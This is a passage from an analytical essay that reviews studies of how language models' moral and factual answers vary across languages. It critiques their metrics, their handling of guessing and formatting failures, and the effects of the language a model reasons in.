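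Asked in the ordinary way, the model gave matching answers in 49.8% of pairs. When it worked through each question in all 13 languages and took a vote, 74.1% of pairs matched. Greater accuracy alone would have raised the figure to 68.1%, so it accounts for about 18 of the 24 points gained, and something else accounts for the other 6.

Like other scores that depend on correctness, this one can't be applied to value questions without choosing a moral standard. One could instead compare value answers with factual answers that are wrong in both languages, since those can't match because they are true. But these will mostly concern obscure facts, on which a model is guessing, so the comparison would make factual answers look unusually inconsistent. Also, nearly every developer would want the same answer on men's right to a job, which makes a model's answers more likely to match across languages,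 much as having a correct answer does for facts.

Chance matches are common on yes-or-no questions and rare on open ones, and they also become more common when a model favors one answer. Qwen and Grok each gave the same answer in all four languages on 83.3% of the Swiss referenda. But Grok voted no so often that its answers would have all matched on about 61% of the referenda even if its votes in the four languages had been unrelated. For Qwen, the figure is about 12%. Correcting for chance matches gives a κ of roughly 0.57 for Grok and 0.81 for Qwen.

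Scores that require unanimity also fall as researchers add languages, even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a model departs from its usual answer 5% of the time in each language, independently. Its answers will all agree on 81% of questions in four languages, 66% in eight and 51% in thirteen.

The choice of languages also affects the comparison. All eight languages that Labat and colleagues used are European, and seven are written in the Latin alphabet. Benchmarks of factual transfer often include Hindi, Japanese and Korean, on which models do worse. Apart from Romansh, the languages used for the value questions were therefore easier for models.

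Researchers also choose the items in value tests and factual tests for different reasons. A proposal reaches a Swiss ballot because people disagree about it, and the winning side's share in these referenda ranged from 50.4% to 84.1%. Labat and colleagues chose survey questions that would reveal ideological leanings. Some factual benchmarks consist of facts that appear in only one language's Wikipedia. Neither kind of test is close to a random sample of the questions people ask.

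Translation is also harder on a word like "duty" than on a date, and even human translators can't always find an exact equivalent.

### Facts vary by category as well

Factual inconsistency also has no single level to compare against. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* measured how much the distribution of a model's answers differed between languages, using four models, six languages and seven kinds of fact. It used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they share no answers.

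| Kind of fact | Average distance between languages |
|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 0.125 |
| Religion | 0.363 |
| City of origin | 0.397 |
| Occupation | 0.405 |

The answers about occupations thus differed more than three times as much as those about capitals. The average distance also varied by language pair. It was 0.126 between Spanish and Swedish and 0.282 between Bulgarian and Korean.

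The study uses kinds of fact that may have several correct answers. Its data list both possible citizenships of people such as the chess player Boris Spassky, who became French. A model that calls someone an actor in German and a director in Spanish may not have made a mistake. These factual questions resemble value questions in that more than one answer is acceptable and the model has to pick one.

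Some of the difference between categories may be sampling noise, because each distribution came from only ten answers. If a model answers "actor" half the time and "director" half the time in both languages, two sets of ten answers will still differ by about 0.15 on average, which is more than the figure for capitals. The study argues that the differences are systematic because they appeared at both temperatures, but ten answers are a noisy sample at either temperature. The ranking is still plausible and matches what one would expect from the number of acceptable answers.

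This further weakens the argument that uneven value answers point to a separate moral cause. Factual answers are uneven too, and they seem to vary most where the answer is most open. How settled an answer is could explain why answers about capitals and men's right to a job seem to vary less across languages than answers about occupations and family duty.

The Qwen models, however, offer weak evidence against a shared cause for factual and moral inconsistency. In Goldman and colleagues' tests, the transfer of facts in Qwen 2.5 leveled off at around 14 billion parameters. On the survey questions, the effect of language fell from 0.35 bits at 7 billion parameters to 0.20 at 32 billion, then rose to 0.28 at 72 billion. That rise would be surprising if the same weakness caused both. But this evidence comes from one model family on 24 survey questions, and the two studies used different languages.

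### A matched comparison

None of these studies tested the same models on factual and value questions in the same format. Both the Swiss test and the study of factual distances included Llama 4 Maverick, but the factual figures are averages over four models, so they can't be used to compare that model's consistency on facts and values.

A fair comparison would use one format for everything, for instance statements that the model accepts or rejects. It would include three kinds of statement:

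| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Value | Caring for a seriously ill parent is mainly the adult child's duty. |
| Fact about opinion | Most Spanish respondents to the 2017 European Values Study agreed that caring for a seriously ill parent is mainly the adult child's duty. |
| Ordinary fact | The 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon opened in 1966. |

The statement about Spanish opinion is factual, but it contains the same moral words as the value statement. If a word like "duty" translates poorly, it should affect answers to both statements.

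The researchers would then match the statements by how consistently the model answers them in English. They would pair a value statement that the model accepts in 80% of its English answers with a factual statement on which it gives its preferred answer 80% of the time, whether or not that answer is right. This removes the advantage that well-known facts have over contested opinions. The value statements should range from near-consensus to sharp dispute, and the researchers should choose them before seeing how any model answers in other languages. They would also need fresh English answers for the comparison, because a statement that scored 80% partly by luck will tend to score differently when retested, and that change could look like an effect of language.

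Every statement would need several independently made translations, checked by bilinguals, and several English wordings. The useful score is disagreement between languages minus disagreement between wordings in the same language, since models also change their answers when a statement is reworded within one language. Half of the statements should be ones the model rejects in English, so that a tendency to say yes in Italian isn't counted as agreement between the languages. Refusals should count as a separate type of answer instead of being excluded.

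Such a test would have to be larger than existing ones. Reliably distinguishing a 20% disagreement rate from a 30% rate requires roughly 300 statements of each kind, more than twice as many as Labat and colleagues released.

If value statements, factual statements about opinion and statements of ordinary fact all changed equally often with the language, a specifically moral cause would explain little. If the first two both changed more often than the ordinary facts, the likely cause would be the moral vocabulary or the model's grasp of the topic. The extra variation would seem to come from the model's own judgments only if the value statements changed more often than both kinds of factual statement.

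## Whether moral answers follow the values of a language's speakers

Suppose a matched test found that a model's value answers change more with the language than its factual answers do. One explanation would be that a question in Hindi leads the model to draw on Hindi speakers' views, so it answers the care-home question roughly as they would. Another would be that the model is worse at Hindi, and its Hindi verdict differs from its English one because it misread the question or guessed. Premise 3 of the causal reading, that moral variation needs no further cause, could still hold if weak Hindi were the reason, but not if the model were following the speakers' opinions.

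The two explanations predict changes in different directions. If prompting in a language leads the model to express its speakers' views, answers should move toward those views and hardly change on questions where those speakers agree with English speakers. The model's Hindi answers should also match Hindi speakers' judgments about as well as its English answers match English speakers' judgments. If the model is just weaker in Hindi, its Hindi answers should match any group's judgments less well than its English answers do.

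A model could also give English speakers' verdicts in every language. Its answers would then be perfectly consistent across languages but would match native judgments poorly wherever a language's speakers disagree with English speakers. Low agreement with Hindi speakers therefore doesn't prove that the model's Hindi is weak, or even that its answers change with the language.

### Scores against native judgments

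Farid and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, on four datasets of moral judgments in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Two of the datasets, MoralExceptQA and ETHICS, record the judgments of English speakers, and models scored highest on them in English. Both explanations predict this, because a model that adopted Hindi speakers' views when asked in Hindi would also agree less with English speakers' judgments.

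The Chinese dataset, CMoralEval, should be more informative, but the models scored close to chance on it. Each item pairs a situation with a right or a wrong action, so guessing would score about 0.5 if right and wrong actions are equally common. The 13 models averaged 0.46 in Chinese and no more than 0.52 in any language. The small English lead over Chinese is therefore weak evidence that models are better at moral questions in English.

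UniMoral has a separate answer key for each language. To build UniMoral, Kumar and Jurgens (2025, *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*) asked speakers of the six languages to choose between two actions in each dilemma. Three people judged each dilemma. Farid and colleagues used 194 dilemmas per language and took the majority choice as correct.

| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
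|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 13 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The averages seem to favor the proficiency explanation. Models match English speakers best and Hindi speakers worst, which would be unexpected if each language elicited its own speakers' views. Farid and colleagues also argue that the native answer keys rule out translation as the main cause.

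Native speakers judged the dilemmas in each language, but the dilemmas all originated in English. Kumar and Jurgens had a Llama model write some of them in English and rephrase others from English Reddit posts. They then machine-translated the dilemmas into the other five languages and checked the translations by hand. An awkward Hindi translation could still have lowered the Hindi scores, although the Hindi-speaking judges read the same translation.

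### Why the lowest scores are too low

The score in the table is weighted F1. For each of the two possible answers, one calculates

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the model's answers of that kind that are correct, and $R$ is the share of the dilemmas with that correct answer that the model got right. One then averages the two values, weighting each by how often that answer is correct.

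Kumar and Jurgens found that people chose the two actions almost equally often. With an even split, a model that guesses at random scores 0.5. A model that always picks the same action scores 0.33, because its $F_1$ is 0.67 for that action ($P = 0.5$, $R = 1$) and zero for the other. The Hindi average of 0.32 is no better than always picking the same action, and 8 of the 13 models scored lower still. Three, including Gemma 4 26B, scored between 0.13 and 0.16.

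A model that understands Hindi poorly should score about as well as guessing, not far below it. To score 0.13 while answering every dilemma, a model would have to choose the opposite of what Hindi speakers chose nearly every time, which would require information about their choices.

A likelier explanation is that many responses contained no usable answer. The prompts required models to reason in the question's language and then give a 0 or 1 in a fixed machine-readable format. If the scoring counted unreadable responses as wrong, a model that guessed and gave a readable answer only 15% of the time would score 0.13. Farid and colleagues mention responses they could not extract a decision from, including a Hindi one in their main worked example, but don't report how common these were.

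The pattern across models also looks more like a formatting problem than a general weakness in the language. Larger models normally know a language better, but the smallest Gemma 4 scored 0.67 in Arabic and the largest scored 0.13. In Hindi, Qwen 3.5 27B scored 0.13 on the ETHICS questions about duties and 0.93 on those about justice. A model that couldn't understand Hindi wouldn't score 0.93. Failing to follow a format in Hindi is a kind of proficiency penalty, but it isn't evidence of what verdict the model would have given.

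Only Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B scored above 0.5 in Hindi. The first scored 0.79 in Hindi and 0.77 in English, and the second scored 0.70 and 0.72. Both matched native judgments about equally well in the two languages, as the cultural explanation predicts. But a model that gave the same verdicts in both languages would also do this if the Hindi and English judges mostly agreed. Testing which explanation is right would require looking only at the dilemmas on which the two groups of judges chose differently.

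The Russian scores are hard to explain by the models' weak Russian alone. On UniMoral, their English and Russian answers differed on at most 13% of the dilemmas. If both languages were scored against the same answer key, that could change accuracy by at most 13 points, but the average F1 score was 18 points lower in Russian. The comparison is rough because F1 isn't quite accuracy, but some of the drop probably comes from Russian judges choosing differently from English ones, or from unreadable answers that lowered the score but were left out of the comparison between languages.

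One of the paper's examples does look like a real language problem. The user has stopped exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking herself, and the model has to judge whether this is a reasonable excuse. Its answer is yes in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, but no in Arabic, on the grounds that the trainer can no longer train effectively, so continuing with her would be pointless. That is a reason to stop, so the Arabic verdict contradicts its own justification. This suggests that the model made an error, and it would be odd to attribute the verdict to the values of Arabic speakers.

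### Whose values appear in the reasoning

If a model draws on the values of a language's speakers when it answers in that language, its explanations might reflect those values. Farid and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B score Qwen 3.5 27B's explanations for ten ethical outlooks. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on overall well-being, had the largest share in every language except Hindi, ranging from 0.38 to 0.56. In Hindi, the largest share was 0.38, for deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules.

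Farid and colleagues see the Hindi result as broadly in line with earlier research on duty and community in South Asia. But the people who judged the Hindi dilemmas also rated how well four principles captured their own choices. Kumar and Jurgens report that all groups rated virtue highly, and that Hindi and Arabic speakers also gave high ratings to respect for rights. Russian speakers were the group that leaned toward deontology, while the model's Russian explanations were mostly utilitarian. Spanish speakers and the model's Spanish explanations both favored utilitarianism, but so did the explanations in four other languages. The comparison is loose, because people rated four principles and the explanations were scored on ten, but it gives little sign that the explanations follow the speakers' values.

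The prompts may also have influenced the result, because some ETHICS prompts named the outlook to use, for instance by telling the model in Hindi that it was an expert in utilitarian ethics. The shares partly reflect how many items of each kind the analysis included. If more Hindi responses to some kinds of item were unusable, the Hindi mix could differ from the others for that reason alone. The automatic scoring was also less reliable in Hindi. When an expert scored 20 Hindi and 20 English explanations, the average error was 0.14 in Hindi and 0.07 in English.

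Farid and colleagues also looked for a direct link between the models' choices and local values. The people who judged the UniMoral dilemmas had filled in a questionnaire on how much they value care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The researchers tested whether the questionnaire answers of each dilemma's judges predicted which action the models chose. They found four links out of a possible 30 (five values in six languages). Fairness predicted the models' choices in English and Spanish, but in opposite directions, and authority and sanctity predicted them in Russian. At the usual 5% threshold, one would expect one or two of the 30 by chance.

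The lack of links is weaker evidence against the cultural explanation than it seems. The models never saw the judges' questionnaires. If the researchers assigned people to dilemmas without regard to content, a judge who cares a lot about loyalty was no more likely to get one dilemma than another. Even a model with exactly the average Hindi speaker's values would then show no link, because its choices depend on the dilemma and not on who judged it. A better test would compare the model's choices with those of most Hindi speakers.

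### Tracing answers to the training text

A model could also follow the values of a language's speakers by repeating moral opinions from its training text in that language. Farid and colleagues tested this with OLMo-2-32B, a mainly English model whose training text researchers can search, by looking for passages in its responses that appear word for word in that text. They checked 26,382 English responses to prompts from all the datasets, 6,072 Chinese responses to CMoralEval prompts, and 970 responses to UniMoral prompts in the five languages other than English.

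About 3.1% of the text in the English responses matched the training text. On UniMoral, the figure ranged from about 1.8% in Hindi to 3.9% in Russian. Correct and incorrect answers overlapped with the training text equally, so copying doesn't seem to have helped the model answer correctly.

One large web collection supplied 72 to 78% of the matching documents for Arabic, Hindi and Spanish responses, about half for Chinese and 18% for Russian. About 97% of the matching web pages for English responses were in English, and 85% of those for Spanish responses were in Spanish. Much of this is automatic, since a Spanish sentence would rarely appear word for word in an English text. A shared phrase is also not a sign that the model learned its morals from that page. The pages that matched Chinese responses most often included articles about the video-game industry and pages from essay-writing services,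 and those for Russian responses included a wikiHow guide to studying for exams.

These results count against the simplest silo account, in which the model looks up a Hindi opinion and repeats it. If it did that, more of its reasoning should match Hindi text. But the search settings capped the density of matches, which may have kept the figures low. Only about 1% of the matched text was in the decision itself, but that means little because the decision is a single digit.

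A search for exact matches could easily miss a looser kind of silo. A model might read thousands of Hindi sentences saying that children owe care to their parents, and later express the same view in words that appear in none of them. The search would find nothing, even though the view came from Hindi text and might appear mainly in Hindi answers. Similarly, a model that learned from Portuguese text what year the Lisbon bridge opened can state that fact in a new sentence. Low overlap therefore doesn't show that knowledge is shared between languages.

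Farid and colleagues conclude more broadly that models must be applying shared abstractions, because similar moral reasoning emerges from different sources. But they found the similar reasoning in Qwen and the different sources in OLMo. OLMo also scored only 0.13 in Hindi and 0.17 in Arabic on UniMoral, so in those languages the researchers were tracing the text of a model that mostly failed the task. A better test would follow Oji and colleagues' experiment on facts by removing the Hindi text about care for parents from a model's training data and checking whether its Hindi verdict moves toward the English one.

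### Advice that changes culture with the language

*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (Jain and Chopra, 2026) gives the clearest recent evidence that the language of a question brings culture into a model's answer. Jain and Chopra wrote 20 questions asking for advice on topics such as health, business and education, based on what people really ask chatbots, and mentioned no culture in any of them. They asked five small and medium-sized models each question ten times in each of six languages (English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese).

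They then translated all the other answers into English and asked another model, Cohere's Command A, to assign each one to a culture: Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American or Jewish. It assigned most answers to the culture associated with the language of the question, so the answers still reflected some of that culture after translation.

It isn't clear how much of this reflects values. An answer about saving money that mentions rupees would probably count as Indian, even if its advice matched the English answer's. That would be localization of facts, of the kind LocQA measured. The categories also matched the languages one to one, and a translated answer may keep phrasing that reveals its original language.

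The same study found that answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew consistently scored lower for quality than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. To check whether the judge was biased against Hindi text, Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher, so the Hindi answers do seem to have been worse. Cultural content and weaker performance can therefore occur together.

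Jain and Chopra also argue that the change in cultural context itself affects answer quality, but their results don't separate this effect from that of the model's skill in the language. Swahili answers could be worse because the model adopts an African setting it knows little about, or because it writes poor Swahili.

There is less evidence about moral judgments. Farid and colleagues cite work by Meltem Aksoy that found different moral profiles across eight languages. However, a different profile in Hindi is not necessarily closer to that of Hindi speakers. The European Values Study questions that Labat and colleagues used would allow a direct test of whether a model's Norwegian answers are closer to those of Norwegians than its English answers are.

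### Trolley problems in 107 languages

An older study did compare models with people in many countries. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, took their human data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected some 40 million judgments about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They put 460 such dilemmas to 19 models in 107 languages. For each language, they recorded how often a model spared humans over pets, more people over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the unfit, and people of high status over those of low status. The misalignment score is the distance between these six shares and the human ones:

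$$\text{MIS} = \lVert p_{\text{human}} - p_{\text{model}} \rVert_2$$

The score runs from 0 to about 2.45, and lower is better. Only three of the 19 models, all versions of Llama 3, scored below 0.6 overall. GPT-4o mini did worst, largely because it made nearly the same choice every time in cases where people were divided.

For most models, misalignment had no clear relation to the number of people who speak a language. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, had misalignment scores of 0.58 in English, 0.51 in Hindi and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. These results are only weak evidence against a proficiency penalty, because the number of speakers is a poor measure of how well a model handles a language. Hindi, for example, has hundreds of millions of speakers but comparatively little text online.

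The scores also do not show that models follow local opinion. A model with the same preferences in every language would also get similar scores everywhere if people's preferences differed little between countries.

When Jin and colleagues grouped languages by Llama 3.1 70B's preferences, the groups made little cultural sense. English was grouped with Finnish and Chinese, and Hungarian with Kazakh and Uyghur. In most languages the model always spared humans over pets, but in a group that included Georgian, Filipino and Maltese it sometimes spared the pets. In the Hungarian group it spared fit people about half the time. Both differences would be expected if the model guessed more often in those languages, since guessing pulls every preference toward 50%. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may guess less, but the example shows that weak performance can easily be mistaken for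 a distinctive set of values.

### Separating weak language from local knowledge

For facts, researchers can separate the two influences. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models have better access to local knowledge in the local language. Comparing a model's Hindi and English scores on questions about India isn't enough to settle this, because the model may know more about India in Hindi but be worse at Hindi in general.

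They solved this with two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first set needs no local knowledge, and the second needs knowledge of a particular place, such as its law, history or festivals. They asked both sets in English and in the local language. On the first set, the difference between the languages reflects only the proficiency penalty. On the second, it reflects the penalty plus any advantage in local knowledge. Subtracting the first difference from the second leaves the advantage. This method is called difference-in-differences.

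The two sets may not be equally hard, so they didn't subtract percentages. They assumed that the probability of a correct answer depends on the model's ability $\theta$ and the question's difficulty $b$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

This makes $\theta - b$ the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. A translation has the same $b$ as the original, by assumption, so the difficulty drops out when one compares two languages on the same question. The three gaps are then

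$$\text{GlobalGap} = \theta_{\text{neutral, local}} - \theta_{\text{neutral, English}}$$

$$\text{LocalGap} = \theta_{\text{specific, local}} - \theta_{\text{specific, English}}$$

$$\text{KnowledgeGap} = \text{LocalGap} - \text{GlobalGap}$$

Here is an invented example, which treats all the questions in a set as equally hard.

| Questions | Correct in English | Correct in Hindi | Difference in log-odds |
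|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 65% | −0.77 |
| About India | 60% | 55% | −0.20 |

The model does worse in Hindi than in English on both sets, but it scored 55% in Hindi on the questions about India, above the 41% expected from its drop on the neutral questions. The KnowledgeGap is −0.20 − (−0.77) = 0.57, which favors Hindi.

Zhang and colleagues found this pattern almost everywhere in tests of about 80 models in 13 languages. Across a representative selection of the models, the GlobalGap was negative in every case and averaged −0.79. It was largest in the languages with the least text, at −1.22 for Telugu and Nepali, and smaller, at −0.54, for Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and French. The LocalGap varied in sign, but the KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of cases. In the strongest models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the penalty was small enough that they usually did better on local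 questions in the local language even without the correction.

Translation may account for part of the KnowledgeGap. The neutral questions were translated from English into the local language, and the local questions were translated into English. If translation makes a question slightly harder, it will make the GlobalGap more negative and the LocalGap more positive, and the KnowledgeGap will include this effect twice. The original exam questions may also have appeared in the training text, which would shift the gaps in the same directions. Native speakers checked the English translations, and the researchers kept only the good ones, so any added difficulty from translation is probably small. But the result still depends partly on the assumption that a translated question is exactly as hard as the original.

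The finding fits the weaker silo account, in which facts remain partly tied to the language they came from. It also makes it plausible that a model has better access to local opinions in the local language. But the test included only questions that have correct answers, so it doesn't show that a model's own moral answers follow those opinions.

### The same design for values

Applying the method to values would require some value questions on which Hindi and English speakers mostly agree and others on which they mostly disagree. A model would answer both sets in both languages, and its score in each language would be how often its answers match the majority view of Hindi speakers. On the agreed questions, English speakers hold the same majority view, so a lower score in Hindi than in English would reflect the proficiency penalty. On the disputed questions, a higher score in Hindi would suggest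 that using Hindi had moved the model's answers toward Hindi speakers' views.

But subtracting the gaps would be misleading. Suppose a model has only one set of values, close to those of English speakers, and its Hindi is so poor that it guesses on three out of every eight yes-or-no questions.

| Questions | Sides with Hindi speakers in English | Sides with Hindi speakers in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
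| Agreed | 90% | 75% |
| Disputed | 35% | 41% |

Guessing in Hindi lowers the model's score on the agreed questions but raises it on the disputed ones, because random answers match Hindi speakers' views half the time and this model's English answers match them less often. The log-odds gaps are −1.10 on the agreed questions and +0.24 on the disputed ones, a difference of +1.34. That would look like a strong tendency toward Hindi speakers' values, which the model doesn't have. The factual version largely avoids this problem because the models it includes do better than guessing on both sets in both languages, so weak Hindi lowers both scores.

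One remedy is to look for results that guessing alone can't produce, such as a model siding with Hindi speakers on clearly more than half of the disputed questions in Hindi but on fewer than half in English. As in the matched comparison, half of the questions should have a Hindi majority for "yes" and half for "no". If the score in Hindi is below 50%, one can estimate the amount of guessing from the agreed questions and check whether the score on the disputed questions is higher than that guessing would produce. In the example, a score of 41% in Hindi would be no evidence of local values, while 48% would be some. This assumes that the model guesses equally often on both sets, but it may well guess more on the disputed questions, since people find those hard too.

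## Where in the process moral answers diverge

A model that judges care homes differently in Hindi than in English may have misread the Hindi question, weighed the considerations differently, or reached the same verdict but expressed it incorrectly in Hindi. Factual answers can go wrong at similar points, when the model recognizes a name, retrieves a fact, or converts the answer into the target language. Under premise 2 of the causal reading, whatever makes factual answers inconsistent also acts on moral content. If so, moral answers should diverge at the same points.

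### The language of the story and the language of the reasoning

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, by Li, Kang and De Bie, describes a dilemma in which wealthy parents refuse to financially support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. She is a recovering addict, and he has dated her for six months. A model condemned the parents when it read the story and reasoned in English, but supported them when it did both in Chinese. To find out which language mattered, the researchers also tested an English story with Chinese reasoning and a Chinese story with English reasoning. In this example, the verdict depended on the language of the reasoning.

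The study used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from the Chinese dataset CMoralEval. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1, completed all four conditions. Four others completed only the two matched conditions, two of them because they did not reason in Chinese when instructed to.

Let $Y(s,t)$ be the share of dilemmas in which a model condemns the person telling the story, when the story is in language $s$ and the reasoning in language $t$. With English ($E$) and Chinese ($C$), the two effects are

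$$\Delta_{\text{input}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(|Y(C,E) - Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) - Y(E,C)|\Big)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(|Y(E,C) - Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) - Y(C,E)|\Big)$$

Each formula changes one language, holds the other fixed, and averages the two results. These are the rates at which Baidu's Ernie 4.5 condemned the storyteller on the Reddit dilemmas:

| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
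|---|---|---|
| English story | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Chinese story | 57.4% | 30.9% |

Changing the reasoning language moves Ernie's rate by about 24 points on average, and changing the story's language moves it by less than 3.

Across the nine models, the average effect on the Reddit dilemmas was 7.2 percentage points for reasoning language and 3.5 for input language. On the Chinese dilemmas it was 6.9 and 3.3. The sizes are uncertain because the rates the paper lists for each model give averages of 11.3 and 7.2 on the Reddit dilemmas and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese ones. Grok's listed rates also move by about 19 points when the reasoning language changes, although the paper reports that only 12% of its verdicts changed. But reasoning language has the larger average effect in both sets of figures.

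The results vary a lot between models. When the researchers repeated the Reddit test on eight models with stories translated by Google Translate, the two effects averaged 7.8 and 3.4 points. Ernie, DeepSeek and Nvidia's small Nemotron model accounted for most of that gap. In the other five, the two effects were about the same size, or the story's language mattered slightly more.

### Changed rates and changed verdicts

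Both formulas measure the net change in how often a model gives a guilty verdict. If switching languages changes 100 guilty verdicts to innocent and 100 innocent verdicts to guilty, the rate stays the same even though 200 verdicts have changed.

Changing the language of the story flips at least as many individual verdicts as changing the language of the reasoning. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the story's language flipped an average of 18.3% of verdicts, and changing the reasoning language flipped 17.8%. On the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 16.1% and 13.1%. The changes caused by the story's language mostly cancel out, within a model or between models, while those caused by the reasoning language tend toward leniency.

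Changing both languages flipped 21% of the Reddit verdicts, barely more than changing either alone. The same dilemmas therefore seem to flip under either change, as one would expect if many were nearly tied.

### Reasoning in Chinese or reasoning as a Chinese speaker

The instruction that set the reasoning language also gave the model an identity. The Chinese version began "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese," and the English version did the same for English. A model might become more lenient because it is writing in Chinese, or because it is imitating the presumed views of a Chinese person.

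Ernie's results suggest that identity matters. When the researchers gave it the Chinese dilemmas in Chinese and told it to reason in English, it never complied. It presumably reasoned in Chinese under both instructions, yet it condemned 43.6% of storytellers as a supposed English speaker and 31.5% as a supposed Chinese one. Ernie also had the largest reasoning-language effect. Among the six models that obeyed the instruction more than 90% of the time, the average effects were closer together, at 5.2 points for reasoning language and 3.5 for input language.

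The researchers tried to separate identity from language in a small control experiment with 30 stories and three models. One prompt used the usual Chinese identity. Another told the model to answer in Chinese but apply the same ethical principles it would use in English. The table shows how often the verdicts under each prompt differed from those under a standard English prompt.

| Model | Chinese identity | Chinese, same principles |
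|---|---|---|
| Ernie | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| Claude | 11.5% | 7.7% |

The paper concludes that identity explains only part of the effect. But with so few stories, the reductions amount to about four verdicts for Ernie and one each for Qwen and Claude. The control also changed two things at once, dropping the identity and adding an instruction to keep the same standards. A cleaner design would use one prompt that asks for reasoning in Chinese without mentioning identity, and another that tells the model it is a native Chinese speaker but has it reason in English.

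An identity can change factual answers too. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* used English prompts to have the model Gemma 3 12B take the perspective of German, Spanish or Bulgarian speakers. In eight of nine comparisons, its factual answers moved toward those it gives when asked in those speakers' language. If identity explains part of the moral result, that part has a factual counterpart, at least for questions with several acceptable answers, like many in this study.

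Models may still use different internal mechanisms to follow an instruction and to respond to a language. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares the values a model expresses by default with those it expresses when told to, and identifies some internal units involved in both kinds of expression and others involved in only one. A prompt that assigns a Chinese identity may therefore be a poor stand-in for an ordinary user writing in Chinese.

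### Noise or leniency

The researchers ran each prompt only once, at temperature zero, so a single changed verdict could be either a modal shift or response variance.

The change in the overall condemnation rate is more informative because it has a direction. When both languages changed from English to Chinese, the 13 models' average condemnation rate fell from about 40% to 34% on the Reddit dilemmas and from 33% to 29% on the Chinese ones. Nine models became more lenient on the Reddit dilemmas, and twelve did on the Chinese ones. Of the Reddit verdicts that flipped when only the reasoning language changed, 68% went from guilty to innocent.

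Lower confidence would have made the models less lenient. On a yes-or-no question, it pulls each answer's probability toward 50%, so a model that condemns 40% of storytellers in English should condemn slightly more when it is less confident. Nemotron behaved this way on the Chinese dilemmas, where its condemnation rate rose from 18% to 32%. For most of the other models, response variance may explain some individual flips but not the shift toward leniency.

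Li and colleagues argue that models keep the same moral priorities in Chinese but become slower to condemn. They had five of the 13 models score each story for moral considerations such as care, loyalty, authority and purity, took the median scores, and then fitted

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \sum_d \beta_d x_d$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model condemns the storyteller, $x_d$ is the story's score on consideration $d$, and $\beta_d$ is the weight the model seems to give it. The intercept $\beta_0$ measures how ready the model is to condemn when all the scores are zero. Between English and Chinese, the ranking of the weights stayed similar (an average correlation of 0.88), but the intercept changed a lot in some models. Ernie's went from 0.22 to −0.94 on the Reddit dilemmas, which means a fall from 55% to 28% in the chance of condemning a story that scores zero on everything.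 Since the five scoring models were also among those being tested, a bias in how they read the stories could affect both the scores and the verdicts, as the researchers acknowledge.

The paper's case studies fit this account less well. In one Reddit story, a couple asks the wife's sister and brother-in-law, who are staying with them, to stop showering together. In English, the model condemned the hosts for imposing a pointless rule on guests under great stress. In Chinese, it sided with the hosts and mentioned that shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese family culture, although nothing in the English story suggests a Chinese family. That looks more like an effect of localization, or of the assigned identity, than of a general reluctance to condemn. The researchers chose these cases for their large shifts, so the cases may not be typical. But a regression over hundreds of dilemmas could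 easily miss a change of priorities that affects only a few of them.

The leniency may not be specific to moral questions. The Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as the English, counted in characters. Chinese needs fewer characters to say the same thing, but lenient verdicts also went with shorter reasoning, so the models may have reasoned less. They may also be less likely to give any negative verdict in Chinese, including "false." Having them judge factual claims true or false in the same four conditions would test this. If they also rejected fewer false claims when reasoning in Chinese, the leniency would be a general tendency in how the models answer, and premise 2 would hold for it.

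### Why a rare name is harder than a verdict

Failures at the output stage seem a poor explanation for moral inconsistency, because a moral verdict needs only "yes," "no" or a letter. Many factual questions, by contrast, require a name that the model has rarely written in the target language.

Labat and colleagues' survey test is good evidence for this argument. The models answered with the same letters or numbers in all eight languages, without having to write any Czech or Norwegian. Some answers still changed with the language, so trouble finding the right word can't be the reason.

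But very common names can cause errors too, as when a model in *Lost in Multilinguality* answered Toronto instead of Ottawa. Asked in Chinese which continent the Vinson Massif is on, BLOOM answered South America instead of Antarctica. The two Chinese names begin with the same piece of text, meaning "south," so the model started correctly and then went wrong. Evidently, a strong competing answer can cause an error even when both names are familiar, and a yes-or-no question always has a competing answer. Even with lettered options, the model could fail at the late step of matching its verdict to the right option. The order of the options affected Labat and colleagues' results almost as much as the language did. Multiple-choice factual tests have the same weakness.

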